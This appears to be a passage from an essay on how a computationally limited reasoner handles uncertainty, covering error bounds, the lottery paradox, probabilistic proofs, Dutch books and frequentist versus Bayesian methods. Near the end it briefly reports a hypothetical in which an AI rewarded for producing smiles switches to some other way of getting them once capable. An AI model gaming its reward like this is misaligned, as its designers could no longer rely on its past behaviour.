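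*Competing with sampling* (2025) made beating random sampling the aim of ARC's research. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) presents the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that whatever one can estimate by sampling, one can estimate at least as well with a "mechanistic" algorithm, which works from the structure of the computation. If the conjecture is true, sampling's accuracy would provide a standard for mechanistic estimates. ARC also states an average-case version.

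The evidence so far comes from particular cases. In experiments Hilton describes, methods that use a small language model's internal workings beat plain sampling at estimating how often the model produces rare outputs. ARC has since developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its algorithms for neural networks with random weights.

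When an event is rare, judging these methods by average squared error can favor always guessing 0 over sampling. If an event has probability one in a million, always guessing 0 has a squared error of 10^−12. Estimating the probability from 1,000 random samples has an expected squared error of about 10^−9, a thousand times larger. Sampling needs about a million samples to match the guess. For rare events, an estimator's low error is therefore evidence that it has learned something only if it beats both sampling and the guess of 0.

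## Can bounded-error answers support long arguments and decisions?

A reasoner usually wants an answer to use as a premise in a longer argument or to act on. In both cases, it has to keep track of the risk of error.

### How risk adds up along an argument

For credences, the basic result is a theorem by the logician Ernest Adams. Define the *uncertainty* of a sentence as one minus its probability. If a conclusion follows from some premises, then

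uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so by the union bound, its uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For a hundred premises with credence 0.99 each, that sum is 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee the conclusion any credence above zero. If the premises were independent, they would all be true with probability about 37 per cent.

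In 1975 Adams and Howard Levine tightened the bound for arguments with redundant premises. If the conclusion still follows without any one of the premises, each premise contributes at most half its uncertainty to the bound. The bound of 3ε in the example of the nine studies comes from the same reasoning.

Adams's theorem assumes coherent probabilities, and a coherent reasoner's uncertainty about a provable or refutable sentence is already 0 or 1. In a small language like Garber's, the theorem still holds for entailments the reasoner is certain of, but it does not limit the uncertainty of a conclusion when the reasoner has overlooked that it follows from the premises.

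Error bounds over coin tosses add up in the same way, without any assumption about the reasoner's beliefs.

The two calculations can give the same figure. Suppose a reasoner tests 230,000 random odd 200-digit numbers with ten rounds of Miller–Rabin and uses the thousand or so that pass as premises. Adding up the error bound of 4^−10 over all 230,000 tests gives a risk of at most about 22 per cent that any premise is composite. Each number that passed is composite with probability at most about one in 4,580, and adding this up over the thousand premises also gives about 22 per cent. The second calculation covers fewer numbers, but unlike the first it needs a prior, here the 1/230 chance that a random odd 200-digit number is prime.

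### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that a reasoner can contradict itself if it takes the simpler approach of accepting every sentence whose risk of error is no higher than some threshold, then treating all the accepted sentences as certain. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. A reasoner that tolerates that risk of error accepts "this ticket will lose" for every ticket, and must conclude that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will.

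Proved error rates don't prevent this *lottery paradox*. The six digits of pi that start at position 10^100 have a million possible values, from 000000 to 999999. Suppose a reasoner shuffles these values at random and goes through the list, answering for each one that it isn't the actual value. Because the shuffle is random, each answer has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, whatever the digits are. Yet exactly one of the million answers is always wrong, and together they rule out every possibility.

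The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, involves no such contradiction in the subject matter. An author believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Similarly, suppose a reasoner answers a million questions, and each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is then about 63 per cent, although the reasoner has good grounds for each. This conclusion requires actual error rates, because an upper limit on them, such as Rabin's, doesn't imply that there are any errors.

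To avoid the lottery paradox, the threshold has to fall as the reasoner accepts more sentences. Lowering it once isn't enough, because even at one in ten million, the paradox returns with seven digits of pi. If the kth answer has an error probability of at most δ/(k(k + 1)), the error probabilities add up to at most δ, however many answers there are. With δ at one in a million, Miller–Rabin needs 11 rounds for the first number, 20 for the thousandth and 30 for the millionth. The extra rounds take little computation, but the method works only for questions that allow amplification. The question about pi doesn't, because repeating the shuffle gives the reasoner no more information about the digits.

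Fresh coin tosses solve a different problem, that of an opponent who exploits past errors. Suppose a reasoner has stored a million numbers it accepted as prime, each with an error bound of one in a million, and an opponent searches the list for a composite and builds an argument on it. The original bound doesn't cover that choice, because the opponent picked the number after seeing the results. If the reasoner tests the number again with new tosses, the bound applies in full, because the opponent chose the number before those tosses.

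Kyburg's remedy was to keep the threshold and give up the rule that a reasoner may freely combine accepted sentences. The reasoner could also accept nothing and keep its credences. It can then consistently assign a credence of 0.999999 to each ticket losing and 0 to all of them losing. But the credences in individual sentences don't determine the credence in a combination of them, and a complete set of credences over 1,000 sentences has to cover up to 2^1000 combinations. A reasoner that can't do this has to use Adams's bound, and loses the advantage over a well-chosen threshold.

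### Does passing a randomised test prove a theorem?

Mathematicians don't accept a run of Miller–Rabin as a proof that a number is prime, however many rounds it has. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that the goal of finding out what is true gives them no good reason for this refusal.

His main example used DNA to test whether a network of one-way links has a route that visits every point exactly once. A researcher makes strands of DNA that represent the points and links, lets them join up in a test tube, and keeps only the strands that contain every point once. Any strand that remains shows a route. If none remains, there is very probably no route, and starting with more copies of each strand makes that conclusion more certain.

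Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, summarises Fallis's arguments against the obvious ways of separating such methods from ordinary proofs. Certainty doesn't separate them, because some accepted proofs aren't certain either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up about 10,000 pages that no one person has followed in full, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps. A standard strict enough to exclude a one-in-a-billion chance of error would exclude that proof too. Mathematicians also can't say that a published proof is certain as long as nobody has made a mistake, because many published proofs leave steps out. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and nobody published it in full for decades.

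In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to think that results confirmed in this way belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

Easwaran accepts all of Fallis's points for the sake of argument, and proposes a different property, *transferability*. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A primality test isn't transferable even if its author publishes every base she used. For example, 42,799 = 127 · 337 has 882 misleading bases, so a dishonest author could list a hundred of them and every calculation would check out. The reader has to trust that the author chose the bases at random, because he can't check this from the list.

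If the bases come from a public source, such as the digits of pi, the author can still search for a composite that passes with those bases. The reader can run the test again with bases chosen by coin flips she trusts. According to Easwaran, she then has new evidence of her own, as when a scientist repeats an experiment, and the author hasn't passed his proof on to her.

The same point applies to interactive proofs. In the sum-check example, a prover who claimed a count of 4 could get that false claim accepted if the verifier's first random number was 0. Anyone can write out a record of that exchange in which every check passes, so the record is convincing only to a reader who trusts that the verifier's numbers were chosen at random.

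Jackson (2009) replied in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that parts of Easwaran's definition of transferability don't suit the question, and that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis took Easwaran's proposal seriously, and accepted in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that his earlier work had considered only individual mathematicians' goals, whereas transferability matters to a community. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians ought to insist on transferability, since the natural sciences manage without it. For primality, mathematicians can insist on it without giving up much, because methods based on elliptic curves produce proofs that any reader can check.

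A second objection compares primality tests to a lottery. In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami argues that someone who relies on a test alone knows only that n is very probably prime. If she knew that n was prime, she could deduce, and therefore know, that the next base drawn won't reveal n to be composite, since no base does so for a prime. But this would be like knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that the odds alone can give anyone such knowledge. Hamami allows that she may still rationally accept that n is prime.

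Hamami also argues that the test differs from ordinary induction because its user knows in advance that it will sometimes fail. That argument seems to apply to published proofs too. Mathematicians know in advance that journals sometimes publish faulty proofs, yet Hamami doesn't conclude that a careful reader of a long proof knows only that the theorem is very probably true.

Zeilberger, who proposed "semi-rigorous proofs", expected mathematical practice to change. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), he imagined an abstract from around 2100 reporting that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost 10 billion dollars. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Easwaran points out that if the conjecture were false, there is no clear upper limit on how likely it would be to pass the checks made so far,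 so those checks have no error bound. Any probability attached to the conjecture would therefore be partly subjective, as MacFie warned. A polynomial identity would suit Zeilberger's scheme better, because one could publish it with a proved error bound and the estimated cost of multiplying it out.

### A ticket on a digit of pi

Someone offers a ticket for 0.05 that pays 1 if the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7, and both sides trust some way of settling the bet. A reasoner with credence 0.1 values the ticket at 0.1 and buys it, for an expected gain of 0.05. The answer "no" suggests refusing the ticket, and "?" gives no guidance.

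The reasoner could answer a separate question for each price, such as "Is the ticket worth 0.05?" and "Is it worth 0.15?" But the price at which its answers change from "yes" to "no" would then be its credence.

A defender of error rates might reply that the answer should be "no, wrong one time in ten on questions of this kind". This does support buying many tickets. For example, tickets on 1,000 consecutive positions would cost 50 in total and pay about 100 if about a tenth of the digits are 7s.

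That calculation requires "wrong one time in ten" to be the actual error rate. Most guarantees in computer science are upper limits, and "wrong at most one time in ten" would be true even if there were no 7s. Such a limit justifies selling tickets on a 7 for more than 0.1, but it can't justify buying them at any price. A buyer needs a lower limit on how often "no" is wrong, and nobody has proved either limit for the digits of pi.

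The seller's choice of tickets matters too. If the seller has computed the digits and offers tickets only where the digit isn't a 7, the buyer loses every time, whatever the rate of 7s among all digits. No known method would let a seller do this at position 10^100.

The buyer needs no credence about pi if the seller lets the buyer choose the digit. The buyer can roll a fair ten-sided die and bet on the result, which is right with probability exactly 1/10 whatever the digit of pi is. A ticket bought for 0.05 then has an expected gain of 0.05, averaged over rolls of the die. The buyer could also buy all ten tickets for 0.50 and receive 1 for certain. If the seller offers only the ticket on 7, neither method works, and the buyer has to judge whether 7 is special.

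### Choosing the class

An error rate can replace a credence if it holds for the right class of questions. Let N again be a 200-digit number, and suppose a ticket that costs 0.01 pays 1 if N is prime. Suppose also that the reasoner treats the share of primes in each class as its credence. The table shows what happens as it considers more facts about N.

| Fact about N that defines the class | Share of primes | Buy at 0.01? |
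|---|---|---|
| It has 200 digits | 1/460 | no |
| It has 200 digits and is odd | 1/230 | no |
| It has 200 digits and ends in 7 | 1/184 | no |
| It has 200 digits, and no prime below 1,000 divides it | 1/37 | yes |
| It has exactly the digits of N | 0 or 1 | only if N is prime |

Each of these shares is right for its class. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a class the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class of all contains only N, so a reasoner with limited computing power needs a further restriction. It has to use the narrowest class that it can recognise in the time available and whose rate it knows.

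The rule doesn't always give an answer. Suppose N ends in 7 and is also one more than a perfect square. Nobody has proved how many numbers of the form "a square plus one" are prime, or even that infinitely many are. The reasoner can use the proved rate for all numbers ending in 7, or a conjectured rate for those that are also one more than a square. Using the proved rate for N means assuming that being one more than a square doesn't affect the chance of being prime, which is a judgement that the theorem behind the rate doesn't support.

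An error rate therefore works as a credence when the reasoner knows the actual rate and no test it can run would pick out a subclass that contains the question and has a different rate. Garrabrant and colleagues' irreducible patterns meet a similar condition. Once the reasoner assumes that the condition holds for the present question, "wrong one time in ten on questions of this kind" recommends the same bets as a credence of 0.1 that the answer is wrong. The error rate also shows where the 0.1 came from, so someone else can dispute the choice of class.

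### Do the arguments for coherence bind a limited reasoner?

Bayesians argue that rational degrees of belief must behave like probabilities. Their best-known argument, the *Dutch book argument*, is that if a person's credences break the rules of probability, someone can offer her a set of bets that each look fair to her but together are certain to lose money. Suppose a reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.12. It will pay 1.20 for ten tickets, one for each digit, and lose 0.20 because exactly one ticket pays 1.

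The opponent in this example needs no knowledge of pi. But in the strict argument, the only possible outcomes are those consistent with mathematics, and the digit has the same value in all of them. If it isn't a 7, paying anything for the ticket on 7 is a sure loss, so a credence of 0.1 violates the rule just as 0.12 does. The statistician Leonard Savage admitted in 1967 that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

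Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, take up Savage's problem. They show how a coherent statistician could learn a digit of pi from random sampling, with the help of an assistant who hides what the samples are about:

1. The assistant draws a square inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. The square covers 2/π of the circle's area, or about 0.6366.
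2. The assistant picks 10^16 random points in the circle and reports only how many fell inside "a certain region".
3. The statistician starts with a uniform prior for the region's share of the area. After the report, her probability is above 0.999 that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990.
4. The assistant knows that the share is 2/π, and therefore reports that her probability is at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

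The method depends on the statistician not knowing which region it is. If she did, coherence would require her to be certain of the digit before sampling the first point.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to let a reasoner be incoherent and to measure its incoherence by dividing its guaranteed loss by a measure of the amount at stake. In one version, the incoherence of a single credence in a mathematical sentence is its distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false. They also prove that if a reasoner with a suitable but incoherent prior updates by Bayes' rule on random samples, then with probability 1 its beliefs concentrate on the true value and its incoherence shrinks to zero. A limited reasoner therefore has some reason to use Bayes' rule even if it can't be coherent.

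*Cox's theorem*, from 1946, derives probabilities from assumptions about plausibility instead of bets. Richard Cox assumed that a number represents how plausible each sentence is, that the number for "A and B" depends only on the numbers for A and for B given A, and that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A. With some further technical conditions, the numbers must be probabilities, up to a change of scale. But Cox also assumed that logically equivalent sentences get the same number, which again requires logical omniscience.

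Neither argument fully applies to a limited reasoner, but both still apply to the logical relations it can recognise. A reasoner that knows the ten digits are mutually exclusive should not give each a credence of 0.12, because the credences add up to 1.2. But if it gives 0.9 to the digit 7 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others, no opponent who is equally ignorant of the digit can guarantee a profit. The arguments don't explain why giving each digit 0.1 would be better.

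A reasoner can also avoid a Dutch book by declining bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues let it set a maximum price for buying a ticket and a higher minimum price for selling it, and it declines to bet at prices in between. Abstention is the extreme case, in which it would buy only for nothing and sell only for 1. Such a reasoner can't lose, but if it treats each ticket separately, it turns down all ten tickets at 0.05 each, even though buying all of them would have earned it 0.50 for certain.

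### Guarantees or approximate Bayesian reasoning

Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, argues that a reasoner with limited computing power should often look for guarantees instead of approximating Bayesian updating. *Frequentist* methods are those that people justify by how well they perform in repeated use or in the worst case, without a prior. (Steinhardt says at the outset that the essay is deliberately one-sided.)

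He finds the Dutch book argument unpersuasive because he would rather match reality than be internally consistent. A trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars shouldn't delay it to make sure that no subset of its trades loses money. He discusses the *complete class theorem* at greater length. It states roughly that for every non-Bayesian method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. The theorem doesn't identify that method or guarantee that it performs well, and finding it may take unlimited computation. For example, always giving credence 0.9 to "the digit is 7" is Bayesian for a suitable prior but is still a bad policy.

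Steinhardt also compares the assumptions behind Bayesian and frequentist guarantees. A Bayesian method is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other if the data came from the prior, an assumption that he says very rarely holds. A typical frequentist guarantee assumes only that at least one model on a list is good.

One of his examples is recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a limited set of measurements. Adding up the probabilities of every possible pattern of zeros would take far too long, but fast methods with guarantees exist. A commenter replied that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory rather than a set of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. On this view, a reasoner may use the fast method and judge its output by how probable it is given the measurements.

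The reply removes much of the conflict over algorithms, but it makes the background theory less useful to a limited reasoner, which can't do the full Bayesian calculation that is supposed to explain the shortcut. The commenter also raised a harder case for the guarantees, in which designers reward an AI system for producing smiles. The system always does this by making people happy, until it becomes capable enough to find another way. A guarantee based on the system's past record covers that change only if the guarantee's assumptions also cover it.

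The prior itself can also cause difficulty. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* is by a statistician who had hoped for a single prior that represents all of a person's beliefs. In its example, 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients have a certain outcome, so the natural estimate for the population is about 80 per cent. But a prior over all the ways in which patients' characteristics might affect the outcome can leave the estimate near 50 per cent, because data from 100 patients provide so little information about everyone else.

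The same thing happens with sentences. Suppose a prior treats the truth values of a million sentences as independent fair coin tosses. The reasoner checks 100 of them at random and finds that 80 are true. Its estimate of the share of true sentences in the whole million moves only from 0.5 to 0.50003. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no prior, shows that the share in a random sample of 100 differs from the true share by 0.2 or more with probability below one in a thousand. A Bayesian can get the sensible answer with a prior that first picks the overall share at random, but according to the draft, each new kind of question needs another such adjustment.

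### Deciding without a prior

A reasoner with no prior still has to decide whether to buy the ticket. It could use *minimax*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Buying at 0.05 could lose 0.05 and refusing loses nothing, so a minimax reasoner refuses, as it would at any price above zero.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each outcome with the best one could have done. If the digit isn't a 7, buying causes a regret of 0.05. If it is a 7, refusing causes a regret of 0.95. The rule keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can, so the reasoner buys. Its behaviour at other prices is less sensible:

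| Price | Credence 0.1 | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | buy | refuse | buy |
| 0.40 | refuse | refuse | buy |
| 0.60 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

On a single ticket, minimax regret amounts to a credence of 0.5. If there is one ticket for each of the ten digits, priced at 0.40 each, a reasoner that applies the rule to each ticket separately will spend 4 on tickets that together pay 1. It can avoid this by treating all ten as one decision, but it needs to know in advance which decisions belong together.

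Worst-case rules do better when the reasoner can randomise. The error bound of a randomised algorithm is itself a worst-case measure, its highest expected error on any question. Andrew Yao showed in 1977 that, for a finite set of questions and a fixed computing budget, the lowest worst-case error of any randomised algorithm equals the average error of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of questions. The minimax guarantee is therefore as good as the result a Bayesian could expect under the least favourable prior. If the real questions are easier, the reasoner may be giving up accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

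Over a long sequence of decisions, a reasoner can limit its total regret relative to a group of advisers. Steinhardt's example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race. The usual method works as follows:

1. Give every adviser the same weight.
2. Before each race, divide the stake among the advisers' bets in proportion to their weights.
3. After the race, reduce each adviser's weight by a factor that depends on how much that adviser lost.

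With m advisers, T races and losses between 0 and 1 per race, a suitable choice of factor keeps the gambler's total loss within

√(T · ln m / 2)

of the best adviser's. For a billion advisers and 10,000 races this is about 322, or 0.03 per race, even if an adversary controls the results. The advisers could equally be a billion heuristics for assigning credences to mathematical sentences. When the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, Steinhardt notes, the method that achieves the guarantee is ordinary Bayesian updating. The limit is then ln m, or about 21, for any number of questions. A Bayesian and a frequentist could run the same program here and disagree only about why it works.

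The guarantee is relative to the advisers, so if they are all bad, the reasoner may be too. Running a billion advisers takes a lot of computation. If the list of advisers is infinite, their starting weights can't all be equal, and the limit is looser for advisers that start with less weight. The weights then act much like a prior. Above all, the method learns only from settled questions, so the price of a ticket on the digit at position 10^100 has to be based on how the advisers did on digits that someone could compute.
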